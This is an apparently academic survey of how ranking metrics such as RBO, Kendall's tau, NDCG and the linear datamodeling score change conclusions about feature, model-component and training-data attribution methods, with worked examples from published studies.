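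### Can score distances hide changes in the top features?

Hwang and colleagues found a much larger difference between metrics when they ran SHAP repeatedly on the same prediction. They compared the top three features, RBO, and the Euclidean distance between the scores from two runs, again with thresholds from a random model. The score distance exceeded its threshold in about 0% of pairs of runs for every dataset and model. With random background samples and a neural network, the top-three comparison exceeded its threshold in 24% to 49% of pairs, depending on the dataset. On the loan-default data, RBO exceeded its threshold in 23% to 42% of pairs for three of the models.

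Hwang and colleagues call this an "illusion of stability", and it can happen. Suppose the third and fourth features have scores of 0.050 and 0.049 in one run and swap scores in the next. The score distance is only 0.0014, but a user who reads the top three features sees a different set.

But the thresholds partly explain the contrast between 0% and 49%. The score threshold comes from a model that distributes a total importance of 0.4 at random around a fixed average pattern. For the ten features in the loan data, its formula gives a threshold of about 0.125, but the average distance between an explanation from a random background sample and one from the full training set was only 0.006 to 0.010. The threshold for the top three instead comes from a model whose noise Hwang and colleagues matched to the variation they observed. A much stricter score threshold would have detected some instability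 too.

How stable SHAP looks also depends on how many top features are compared. On the smaller credit and diabetes datasets, the same neural network's top three features exceeded the threshold in 28% and 30% of pairs, but the top feature stayed first in 96% to 97% of runs, compared with only 70% on the loan data. On the smaller datasets, SHAP would therefore look stable to someone who acts only on the top feature, but not to someone who acts on the top three.

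Score distance and top-three overlap mostly gave the same result for which way of sampling background data stays closest to the full training set. Replacing the data with cluster averages was much worse than random sampling on both. The evidence is mixed for CTE, which selects a representative subset of rows. Its average score distances were 0.006 to 0.009 across the models, similar to or slightly better than random sampling. But for the decision tree, its top three differed from the full-data explanation in 16% of cases, compared with 6% for random sampling. Since the score distances cover several models rather than the decision tree alone, this is only weak evidence that the choice of metric reverses the ranking of CTE and random sampling.

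Such swaps cause little regret if the features are nearly equal in importance. Hwang and colleagues show that small gaps in importance are common on average but don't measure them within individual explanations.

### Neighbouring pixels

Top-$k$ measures also penalize swaps between items that mean nearly the same thing. This is clearest in images, where a highlighted region can shift by one pixel and lose most of its overlap with the original.

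Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, studied explanations of images before and after tiny changes to the input. They propose counting a top pixel as matched if it lies within $w$ pixels of a top pixel in the other explanation. If $S_k$ and $T_k$ are the top pixels before and after the change, and $N_w(S_k)$ contains every pixel within $w$ rows and columns of one in $S_k$, their recall measure is

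$$\frac{|T_k \cap N_w(S_k)|}{k} .$$

Their precision measure expands $T_k$ instead. For one picture of a flower, the top 1,000 pixels had an overlap of 0.14. With $w$ = 1, recall was 0.25 and precision was 0.37. With $w$ = 2, recall was 0.40 and precision was 0.62. A second repair selects the highest-scoring pixels that aren't close to each other, so that one small region can't fill the whole list. With both repairs and $w$ = 2, recall for the same picture was 0.95.

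The repair can change which method looks most stable. Kamath and colleagues added random noise to images and compared six methods on two versions of an image classifier. For the standard version, plain overlap and recall with $w$ = 3 ranked the methods identically. For a version trained to resist adversarial changes to images, they didn't:

| Method | Plain overlap | Recall, $w$ = 3 | Recall, $w$ = 3, spread-out pixels |
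|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| LRP | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Simple gradient | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Image times gradient | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| GradSHAP | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

LRP, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, ranks second by plain overlap and last with the tolerance. This change of order is much clearer than any in Katakam's results, although it concerns stability rather than correctness.

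A higher score with a wider window may not reflect stability alone, because widening the window can never lower the score. With $w$ = 3, each top pixel covers a square of 49 pixels. If two explanations each scattered 1,000 top pixels at random over a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, their expected overlap would be 0.02, but their expected recall would be about 0.6. The chance level is higher when the pixels have to be spread out, and much lower when they form a tight cluster. A method can therefore gain from the wider window just by scattering its top pixels. LRP's low score could mean that its pixels moved further than those of other methods, or that they were more clustered.

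The repair seems to detect some real similarity. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, overlap of the top 100 pixels after an attack was about 0.4, while precision with $w$ = 1 was above 0.9. Scattered pixels would score 0.13 and 0.71 by chance. Rescaled for chance, the scores are about 0.3 and at least 0.66, still a large increase.

Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare explanations before and after a change, and report that 70% of answers supported the tolerant measure. This is weak evidence because only a preference for the original explanation counted against the measure. An answer counted as support if the person found the two explanations the same, found them different but both relevant to the image, or preferred the altered one.

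### Synonyms

In text, Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, gives partial credit when an attack replaces a word with a synonym. One example is a patient's message saying "I've been feeling really sick and I have a rash all over my body." The attack changes "really sick" to "real sickly" and, in the next sentence, "worried" to "alarmed". The explanations of the model's diagnosis are:

| Place | Original | After the attack |
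|---|---|---|
| 1 | rash | body |
| 2 | body | rash |
| 3 | worried | alarmed |
| 4 | really | feeling |
| 5 | sick | sickly |
| 6 | feeling | over |
| 7 | over | real |

The similarity scores with and without credit for synonyms are:

| Measure | Standard | With synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| "Kendall" | 0 | 0.23 |
| Spearman's footrule | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| RBO, $p$ = 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
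| RBO, $p$ = 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| RBO, $p$ = 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

The standard scores unfairly penalize the explanation method. Once the attack has removed "worried" from the message, the method can't list that word, so listing "alarmed" instead isn't a sign of instability.

But the new RBO scores are too high, and they hide the change in the top-ranked word. The lists have different words in first place, and the attack replaced neither. Even if all three replacements counted as perfect matches, RBO would be only 0.48 at $p$ = 0.5 and 0.65 at $p$ = 0.7. The published 0.88 and 0.89 are possible only if the calculation also gives credit for "rash" and "body", which aren't synonyms.

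The measure labelled "Kendall" isn't Kendall's tau either. It is 1 minus the share of positions where the two lists have different words, which is the same as Krishna and colleagues' rank agreement. Burger's conclusion that Kendall's tau is poorly suited to such attacks therefore applies to a much stricter measure than tau.

The choice of measure strongly affected how vulnerable the explanations appeared. Burger ran separate attacks against each measure and counted an attack as successful if it pushed similarity below a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the success rate on tweets was 100% for the "Kendall" measure, 88% for Jaccard similarity and 7% for RBO with $p$ = 0.9. Giving credit for synonyms reduced these rates to 86%, 0% and 0%. The original rates aren't directly comparable, because a similarity of 50% doesn't mean the same thing on each scale, but the same explanations could look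 fragile or robust in a paper that reported only one of them.

The result also depends on the method used to identify synonyms. Burger's main analysis uses word embeddings, which place words that appear in similar contexts close together and can give some credit to unrelated words. Averaged over four thresholds, the Jaccard success rate on the Twitter data fell from 54% to 1% with embeddings but only to 34% with a thesaurus. On the medical messages, it fell from 64% to 8% with embeddings and to 28% with a thesaurus. Burger concludes that the choice isn't particularly important, but for Jaccard similarity it determines whether most of the apparent instability disappears.

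A simpler fix is to treat each replaced word and its replacement as the same item. The attack records which word it replaced, so matching them requires no judgment about meaning. In the example above, Jaccard similarity becomes 1 because both lists contain the same seven items. RBO at $p$ = 0.5 is only 0.48 because the top two items have swapped places.

### Correlated features

Two features in a table of data can carry nearly the same information. Giles, Hosseini and colleagues (2022), in *Faking feature importance*, adapted RBO to account for this while studying whether artificial data, generated to protect privacy, gives the same feature importance as the original data. At each depth, their version pairs the features in one list with those in the other to maximize the sum of their absolute correlations, then divides that sum by the depth. It combines the resulting values across depths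 as standard RBO does.

Suppose one list starts with income and then age, and another with salary and then age. If income and salary have a correlation of 0.9 and neither correlates with age, plain overlap is 0 at depth 1 and 0.5 at depth 2. Correcting for the correlation raises these values to 0.9 and 0.95.

The correction is useful when a model could have used either of two features. In one of Giles and colleagues' tests, all five features were equally informative and four were redundant. Their importance scores were almost equal, and their ranking on the original data changed at random from run to run. Plain RBO was low as a result, while the corrected version measured similarity more reliably.

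But the corrected score can never be lower than plain RBO, and the score expected by chance rises as the features become more correlated. If all the features were perfectly correlated, every ordering would get the maximum score. Giles and colleagues account for this by plotting the scores of random orderings next to their results.

A correlation in the data also doesn't mean that the model treats two features alike. A lending model might use an applicant's postcode and ignore race, although the two are correlated. An explanation that names race would be wrong, and the error would matter to the applicant and perhaps to a court, but the corrected measure would give it credit. For comparisons with a reference ranking, it is safer to give credit only when measured effects show that the model responds to both features in the same way.

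Researchers can also group interchangeable items before scoring them, as LIME does with superpixels, and then use an ordinary top-weighted metric. Readers can see the groups and easily calculate the chance level from the number of groups. If a tolerant metric is necessary, publishing the plain score and the tolerant metric's chance level alongside it helps readers tell whether the explanations are similar or the metric is lenient.

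## Does the metric change the verdict on methods that score parts of a model?

The metric changes the verdict in several 2026 studies, mostly when the question is whether an improvement to a low-compute method is worth the extra compute. An improvement can leave the whole-list correlation almost unchanged and still move an important component high enough in the ranking for someone to test it. It can also make thousands of scores more accurate without finding any more of the important components. These studies have an advantage over most work on input features because, with enough compute, researchers can measure each component's effect directly.

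### How the cheap estimate misses components

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one from a matched prompt, and it takes one run of the model for each component. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching every component from two forward passes and one backward pass.

A gradient describes the effect of a small change, but patching often makes a large one. Kramár and colleagues identify two ways in which this hides important components:

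- **Saturation.** An attention weight close to 1 barely responds to small changes in its inputs, so the gradient is almost zero. A patch can still be large enough to push the weight down to 0.2.
- **Cancellation.** Suppose a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

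An overestimate costs only one wasted test, because the exact measurement exposes it. An underestimate is worse, because nobody may ever test the component.

### Recall per exact measurement

This suggests a metric based on the number of exact tests. Suppose a researcher works down the cheap list and tests each component in turn. If $T_k$ is the set of the true top $k$ and $\text{pos}(i)$ is component $i$'s position in the cheap list, the number of tests needed to find all of $T_k$ is

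$$c_k = \max_{i \in T_k} \text{pos}(i) .$$

A perfect list needs $k$ tests, and a random one needs $k(n+1)/(k+1)$ on average. In the ten-item example, the numbers are:

| Items wanted ($k$) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with method A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tests with method B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the invented list of 1,000 items, finding the top ten takes ten tests with the method that has a perfect top ten and a shuffled tail. It takes 1,000 tests with the method that moves the top ten to the end, although that method's tau is 0.960.

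Kramár and colleagues use a version of this metric that also counts the compute used to make the estimates. They summarize it in one number by dividing the compute needed at each $k$ by the compute needed with a perfect list, then taking a geometric mean of these ratios with weights of 1/$k$. If the compute for the estimates is left out, method A scores 1.20 and method B scores 2.13, where 1 is perfect.

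The summary can hide a useful improvement. The fix for cancellation takes an extra backward pass for each layer, and this upfront compute makes the method look worse on the summary than the version without the fix. But the fix finds some components that the other version ranks far too low. For a researcher who needs to find every important component, the compute required for each $k$ is a better measure.

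Because $c_k$ depends on the worst-placed component, one mistake can change it greatly. Kramár and colleagues therefore also report a version that requires finding only 90% of the top $k$. Their best method has far fewer problems by that measure, so it badly misplaces only a small minority of the important components.

Calculating $c_k$ requires exact measurements of every component, so $c_k$ is a metric for test cases. In normal use, a researcher doesn't know when the search has found the true top $k$. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random subsets of components and comparing the subsets that contain a given component with those that don't. If effects roughly add up, this gives an upper confidence bound on the largest effect among the untested components.

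### A correction that barely changes tau

Zhang and Wang improve attribution patching by adding a term for curvature:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta ,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output measure $M$ with respect to the activation. They compared the ranking of attention heads before and after the correction with the ranking by measured effect. The tasks were name completion, factual completion and Greater-Than, which involves comparing two-digit numbers.

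| Model and task | Tau before | Tau after | NDCG@5 before | NDCG@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 0.568 | 0.567 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 0.687 | 0.689 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 0.350 | 0.352 | 1.000 | 0.699 |
| Pythia-410M, Greater-Than | 0.582 | 0.585 | 1.000 | 0.869 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 0.650 | 0.654 | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 0.719 | 0.734 | 1.000 | 0.869 |

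Tau before the correction ranges from 0.35 to 0.72, and the correction changes it by at most 0.015. In three of the six settings, the correction raises tau and lowers NDCG@5, so whether it helps depends on the metric.

These reversals are small. The NDCG values are consistent with a gain of 1 for each of the true top five heads and 0 for all others. On that scale, a score of 0.869 means only the fifth-place head is wrong, which matters little if the fifth and sixth heads have similar effects. A score of 0.699 means the third- and fifth-place heads are wrong. Zhang and Wang attribute this larger drop to large patches that make the correction overshoot, and they say splitting the correction into three or more steps fixes it.

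They argue that the correction's main benefit is at the boundary of the circuit, the set of heads that a researcher decides are involved in the task. Their example is L4H11, which ranks 7th by measured effect on GPT-2's name-completion task but 27th by attribution patching. The correction raises its estimated effect from 0.174 to 0.404, compared with a measured 0.765, and moves it to 12th. This fixes the order of at most 15 of the 10,296 pairs of heads, so it can't raise tau by more than 0.003.

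The top of the list changes more. The overlaps below come from the paper, and together with L4H11's positions they determine how many tests a researcher would need:

| Heads wanted | Overlap before | Overlap after | Tests before | Tests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 90% | 27 | 12 |
| 15 | 93% | 100% | 27 | 15 |
| 20 | 95% | 100% | 27 | 20 |
| 26 | 96% | 100% | 27 | 26 |

Attribution patching finds 19 of the 20 reference heads in its top 20, missing only L4H11, and the corrected version finds all 20. A researcher who needed only 18 of the 20 would have to run 18 or 19 tests with attribution patching and 18 with the corrected version. On GPT-2, the corrected estimates take 1.1 seconds per prompt to compute, compared with 0.4 for attribution patching alone.

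The paper's ranking scores for the same task don't show this gain. NDCG@20 is 0.968 both before and after the correction, which is the score for a list whose only mistake is in 20th place. NDCG@10 is 1.000 before the correction, which is inconsistent with an overlap of 80%. The two analyses probably used different prompts or definitions, so L4H11 shows that the correction can help at a boundary, but it is weak evidence that the correction usually does.

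Results from 200 Greater-Than prompts are better evidence. On GPT-2, a five-step version of the correction raised the average top-5 overlap from 70.1% to 83.2% and the top-20 overlap from 49.1% to 53.8%. On Pythia-410M, the one-step version raised top-5 overlap from 76.0% to 80.4%, even though NDCG@5 fell on the same task. These two top-five metrics probably disagree because overlap is calculated on a separate list for each prompt and then averaged, while NDCG scores a single list of effects already averaged over prompts.

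### More accurate scores, same top ten

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, uses some exact measurements to estimate the error in attribution patching. In one experiment, they scored all 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B and limited themselves to 256 exact measurements. They used 64 on a representative sample of neurons and the other 192 on the neurons with the largest estimates. They then shifted the estimate for every unmeasured neuron by the median error in the sample.

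The main metric is the mean absolute error over all components, and recall of the ten largest effects is secondary. The baseline uses all its checks on the largest estimates. To make the comparison fair, Zhang and colleagues give it as many checks as fit into Guided-AP's total running time, which includes the time for the sample and the fitting.

Guided-AP's mean error was 17% to 26% lower than the baseline's on three tasks, but both methods had nearly perfect top-ten recall. Guided-AP is therefore clearly better for estimating every neuron's effect accurately, but the two methods are tied for finding the ten most important neurons.

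This follows from the design, because the ten largest effects are nearly always among the neurons that both methods measure exactly. Guided-AP's advantage comes from the other 14,080 neurons, and adding the same amount to all of their estimates doesn't change their signed order. It can change their order by absolute size, but only among neurons that mostly don't matter to this user.

A second version learns from earlier prompts which attention heads tend to have large errors, and checks those first on new prompts. This sometimes improves one metric while worsening another. In one setting, a variant that learns from estimates of curvature reduced mean error by 11%, but top-ten recall fell from 99.2% to 97.0%. In some other settings with only 16 checks per prompt, recall fell by 3 to 7 percentage points. Choosing heads by expected error risks this because a check used on a badly estimated but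 unimportant head is not available for one near the top-ten boundary. In most settings, though, the confidence intervals for the change in recall included zero.

For the learned versions, the verdict depends as much on which computation is counted as on the metric. Zhang and colleagues count the earlier measurements, fitting and model loading, and project the total computation for analyses of different lengths. With 100 prompts, checking more of the largest estimates was always better than using a learned version. With 1,000 prompts, it was significantly better in 108 of 120 comparisons and never significantly worse. The learned versions had lower error in some settings with 10,000 prompts. Leaving out the computation used for learning would have made them look useful with far fewer prompts.

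### When Pearson and Spearman disagree

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces how features influence each other inside FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. The features are patterns of activity that a separate network learned to recognize. For each of 86 target features, Mazur and colleagues built a graph that predicts how strongly earlier features affect later ones. They took 30 influential features from each graph, switched them off one at a time in the original model, and measured the change in the other 29. This gave up to 870 pairs of predicted and actual effects per graph.

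| Target feature | Median Spearman | Median Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| In the text part of the model | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| In the image part of the model | 0.69 | 0.78 |

By Pearson's correlation, the graphs are about equally accurate for text and image features. By Spearman's, they are clearly less accurate for text features.

Mazur and colleagues attribute the gap to how the graphs order weak effects. Pearson's correlation depends mostly on a few pairs with large effects, which the graphs predict well. Among pairs with small or medium predictions, the actual effects can differ by a factor of ten or more even when their predictions are nearly the same, and this scatter is wider for text features. Spearman's correlation gives the order of these pairs as much weight as the order of pairs with large effects.

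Much of this scatter, which they call noise, is probably real error in the graph's predictions for weak effects. It isn't the sampling noise that makes the tail of a reference ranking unreliable, because each comparison uses one prompt and averaging over more prompts wouldn't remove it. Spearman's correlation is appropriate if the user cares about weak effects, since it penalizes that error. Pearson's is more relevant if the user only wants the strongest influences, although overlap among the strongest pairs would be a more direct test.

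### The best set may not contain the highest-ranked components

All the metrics so far compare components one at a time, but researchers often want a set of components that together explain a behaviour. Suppose three heads have individual effects of 5, 4 and 3. The first two do the same job, so patching both has an effect of only 5. The third works independently, so patching it with the first has an effect of 8. A method that ranks the heads correctly by individual effect gets a perfect score on every ranking metric, but its top two heads have a smaller joint effect than the first and third.

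For two components, the leading interaction term is

$$\Delta_{12} - \Delta_1 - \Delta_2 \approx \delta_1^{\top} H_{12}\,\delta_2 ,$$

where $H_{12}$ describes how changing one activation alters the gradient for the other. Zhang and Wang's correction leaves this term out, because it concerns the effect of each component alone. Searching all possible sets is impossible in practice, since 144 heads form more than 700 trillion sets of ten. A greedy search, which repeatedly adds the head that increases the joint effect most, would need only 1,395 runs per prompt, but it can miss components that matter only in combination.

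Mazur and colleagues found what may be such a combination. One feature in FLUX.1 is active on the word "dog" and seems to suppress features for cats. Inverting it on prompts for dogs produced no cats in 36 images, and strongly suppressing the dog features produced one. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36% of images. The joint test used different intervention strengths, so it doesn't completely isolate the interaction. Still, someone who tested only the first feature would have concluded that it did nothing.

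Joint tests avoid this problem, but they also depend on the choice of metric. Zhang and Wang built circuits from connections between components and evaluated them with two scores from a circuit benchmark. For one score, they kept the connections with the highest signed values and measured how much of the model's performance the circuit recovered. For the other, they kept the connections with the largest absolute values and measured how far the circuit's behaviour was from the full model's. On name completion in Gemma-2-2B, plain attribution patching ranked last of four methods for recovering performance but first for matching the full model's behaviour. In the other five settings, the five-step correction beat both gradient-only methods on both scores.

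A joint test also needs a suitable control. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two fast methods on six tasks. The two methods' scores for the same example had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.36, and the sets of heads and larger blocks they selected for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of 0.23. The methods agree only weakly by either metric, yet for most tasks, switching off the selected set lowered accuracy more than switching off a random set with the same mix of component types.

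Much of what both methods select is important for many tasks, so this result is weak evidence that they find the parts responsible for each one. Switching off a task's own set lowered accuracy more than switching off another task's set by only 0.7 percentage points with one method and 5.4 points with the other. A researcher who wants the components specific to one behaviour should compare the selected set with sets for other behaviours as well as with random ones.

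## How are methods that score training examples compared?

Researchers usually compare methods that score training examples with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests whether a method's scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. A method can do well on this test without finding the most influential examples. Other tests evaluate only the highest-ranked examples, but they either require much more retraining or measure something other than influence.

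### What LDS ranks

The developers of TRAK, an attribution method based on gradients, introduced LDS in 2023. For one query, such as a test image, it works as follows:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, all of the same size (often half of the data).
2. Train a new model on each subset $S$ and record its output for the query, for example the log-odds of the correct class. Training is partly random, so researchers often repeat it with several seeds and average the outputs. Call the average $F(S)$.
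3. Add up the method's scores for the examples in each subset: $G(S) = \sum_{i \in S} g_i$, where $g_i$ is the score of example $i$.
4. Calculate Spearman's rho between $F(S)$ and $G(S)$ across the $M$ subsets.

The LDS in a paper is normally the average over many queries.

In step 4, LDS uses Spearman's rho to compare two rankings of subsets, not of individual training examples. With 50 subsets, each ranking has 50 entries, however many examples the training set has. Every subset contains a mix of important and unimportant examples, so a top-weighted version of rho wouldn't make LDS give more weight to the important ones.

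### What LDS rewards when effects add up

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) makes LDS easier to analyse by replacing Spearman's rho with Pearson's correlation and using all subsets of the chosen size instead of a sample of them. This version has a simple form when effects are additive, meaning that example $i$ always changes the output by $e_i$, whatever else is in the training set, so that $F(S) = c + \sum_{i \in S} e_i$.

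Let $p$ be the share of the $n$ examples in each subset. An example's presence in a random subset (1 if present, 0 if not) has a variance of $p(1-p)$. The presences of two different examples have a covariance of $-p(1-p)/(n-1)$, because including one leaves less room for the other. Adding up all the terms gives

$$\text{Cov}(F,G) = p(1-p)\,\frac{n}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i-\bar e)(g_i-\bar g) .$$

The variances of $F$ and $G$ have the same factor in front, so it cancels:

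$$\text{Pearson LDS} = \frac{\sum_i (e_i-\bar e)(g_i-\bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i-\bar e)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2}} .$$

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the method's scores and the true effects. With the scores assumed earlier for the ten-item example, it is 0.996 for method A and −0.324 for method B, whereas Spearman's rho over the items is higher for method B.

Because all subsets have the same size, adding the same number to every score changes every $G(S)$ equally and leaves LDS unchanged. If each example instead entered a subset independently with probability $p$, the result would be the cosine similarity between the scores and the effects, and adding a constant to the scores would change it.

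The standard Spearman version behaves almost the same way. Sums over thousands of examples tend to be close to normally distributed, and when they are, Spearman's rho is $(6/\pi)\arcsin(r/2)$ for a Pearson correlation of $r$. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared the two versions in 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of models and reported differences of at most about 0.02.

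Large effects therefore count according to their size, but a great many small ones can still outweigh them. Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples. Ten have an effect of 1, and the others have small random effects with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The squared effects add up to 10 for the ten large ones and about 125 for the rest, so the large ones hold only 7.4% of the total. Now compare two methods:

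| Method | Top-10 overlap | Pearson LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the ten large effects exactly and everything else 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Scores everything else exactly and the ten large effects 0 | 0 | 0.96 |

In general, if the head holds a share $s$ of the squared effects, the first method scores $\sqrt{s}$ and the second $\sqrt{1-s}$.

The small effects here are real, unlike the noisy tails that distort Kendall's tau, and together they produce about 93% of the variation between models trained on random halves of the data. The second method is therefore better for predicting what happens when a random half is missing, while the first is better for crediting or removing the ten most influential examples.

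How often this happens depends on how concentrated influence is. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small fraction of training examples accounts for most of the influence in several datasets. That makes the problem less severe, but even 0.1% of its largest training set, which has about 11.4 million examples, is 11,400 examples.

### When effects don't add up

If three documents contain the same fact, removing any one of them from the training data may change nothing, while removing all three leaves the model unable to reproduce it. No set of fixed scores for the documents can predict both results.

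Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, built a task with this kind of redundancy. Each query chains several relations, such as "add 4, then add 7, then add 3", and different groups of training examples teach the same relation. They trained transformers on many combinations of the 24 groups, then fitted several statistical models that predict a transformer's performance from the groups it was trained on. They tested these predictions in two ways, first on new combinations of groups, much as LDS does, and then by removing every group that taught one relation.

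| Statistical model | Error on new combinations | Error on targeted removal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with one fixed score per group | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Sparse, with interactions of up to three groups | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| Tensor train, with interactions of any size | 0.071 | 1.40 |

The sparse model predicts new combinations much better than the linear model, but its error on targeted removal is more than twice as large. Both gaps are many times larger than the variation between repeated fits. One likely reason is that random combinations rarely lack every source of a relation. If three groups teach the relation and each is present half the time, only one combination in eight lacks all three.

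This is the clearest case of a ranking reversing between random subsets and a targeted test, although it compares the prediction errors of fitted models rather than the LDS of attribution methods. The tensor train is best on both tests, so only the order of the weaker models changes. Heidari and colleagues also designed the task to have strong interactions. When they fine-tuned a language model on different mixes of sport and music examples, the linear model explained 58% of the variance in held-out results, and a single tensor model explained 67%.

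Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, try to find the training images from which an image generator learned a concept such as eyeglasses, and they reject LDS for this problem. They argue that if more than half of the training images show the concept, many of them remain after LDS removes the most influential 50%, so the model can still learn the concept.

Standard LDS draws its subsets at random rather than removing the most influential examples, so this description is wrong, but the objection still holds. Suppose 10,000 of 20,000 images show glasses. A random half contains 5,000 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 35. Every retrained model therefore gets almost the same number of images with glasses, and LDS can't measure what happens when they become rare.

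Park and colleagues also object to how much compute LDS requires. They estimate that it often needs 64 or more retrained models, and that training a minimally useful text-to-image model takes about 8 GPU-days. That adds up to more than 500 GPU-days.

### How retraining noise lowers LDS

Training twice on the same subset gives two different outputs. Let $\lambda$ be the variance that comes from the random seed divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. If a researcher averages $R$ seeds per subset, Vary and colleagues show that the expected Pearson LDS is roughly

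$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}} ,$$

where $\rho$ is the value without seed noise. They estimated $\lambda$ on three common benchmarks. From their estimates, the highest scores that a perfect method could expect are:

| Benchmark | $\lambda$ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI questions, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
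| WikiText-2 articles, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

An LDS of 0.40 from five seeds corresponds to a noise-free score of about 0.52 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.41 on QNLI. Comparing raw scores across benchmarks is therefore misleading.

The factor is the same for all methods on any one query, so it doesn't change which method scores higher on that query. It can change which method has the higher average across queries, because queries with noisy outputs count for less. Suppose one method has noise-free scores of 0.9 on a query with $\lambda$ = 3.43 and 0.3 on a query with no noise, while another has 0.5 and 0.6. The first method has the higher average, 0.60 to 0.55. With one seed per subset, the second has the higher average, 0.42 to 0.36.

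Attribution scores are also noisy, since many methods depend on a randomly trained model or a random projection. Averaging the scores from $E$ runs reduces this noise, and the factor has the same form, $1/\sqrt{1+c/E}$. But $c$ differs between methods, so comparing one method averaged over 30 models with another run on a single model can favour the worse method. Vary and colleagues could predict the LDS of large ensembles to within 0.008 from two runs, or five for the noisiest method.

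The correction for seed noise needs at least two seeds per subset. It estimates the variance between seeds, divides it by the number of seeds per subset, subtracts the result from the variance of the averaged outputs, and recalculates the correlation. It needed two to five times fewer retrained models to reproduce the standard five-seed LDS with the same accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds estimated the noise-free score with much less bias than averaging 20 seeds without it.

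A small number of subsets also biases Spearman's rho. Its expected value is

$$\rho_s + \frac{3(\tau-\rho_s)}{M+1} ,$$

where $\rho_s$ and $\tau$ are Spearman's and Kendall's correlations over all possible subsets. Since $\tau$ is usually closer to zero, LDS comes out too low. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with a correction for this bias were as accurate as 96 without it.

These corrections reduce bias, but a handful of subsets is still too few to compare two methods. Dagli and colleagues used only five subsets to compare methods on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe responses. AirRep, which learns to predict influence from text, scored 0.461, and their own method, STRIDE, scored 0.400. With five subsets, rho between unrelated lists has a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over 500 queries reduces this noise less than 500 independent measurements would, because every query is tested on the same retrained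 models and the errors are therefore correlated. AirRep's lead is weak evidence that it is better than STRIDE.

### One model or many?

LDS evaluates predictions about a training procedure, but users often want to explain one finished model. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that evaluating the procedure is unfair to methods such as TracIn, which follow a single training run.

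With a noise ratio of $\lambda$ = 3.43, the choice of subset explains only 1/(1 + 3.43) = 23% of the variance in a single CIFAR-10 model's output, and the seed explains the rest. A method with a perfect noise-free LDS could therefore still explain little about why one particular model's output differs from another's.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated TRAK scores from a GPT-2 model before it was fine-tuned on WikiText-2. These scores had an LDS of 0.182, compared with 0.161 for scores from the fine-tuned model. With only 50 subsets the difference may be noise, but a method can do as well on LDS without using the fine-tuned model.

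### Tests that look only at the top

The most direct test of the top of a ranking is to **remove the top $k$ examples and retrain**, then compare the change in output with the change from removing $k$ random examples. In the ten-item example, if effects are additive, removing the top three examples changes the output by 24 for method A and 1.8 for method B.

This test takes a lot of compute because each method has a different top $k$ for each query. Testing five methods on 2,000 queries would require retraining 10,000 models, even with one seed each. LDS can use the same collection of models for every method and query. Vary and colleagues trained 12,000 models for CIFAR-10 (300 subsets with 40 seeds each) and used them to test several methods on 2,000 queries.

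Seed noise increases the number of models researchers must train. If removing the top $k$ examples changes the output by half the standard deviation between seeds, they need about 63 models trained with those examples and 63 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. They can reuse the models trained on the full data, but each new set of removed examples requires training new models.

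A **flip test**, also called a brittleness test, counts how many top-ranked examples a researcher has to remove before the model's prediction changes. A lower count is better. The test needs no choice of $k$, but how far down the ranking it goes depends on how confident the model is. Suppose the prediction in the ten-item example flips once the removed effects add up to 20. Method A then needs three removals and method B needs six. If the threshold is 26, method A needs nine and method B needs seven, because method A leaves the largest of the small effects until last.

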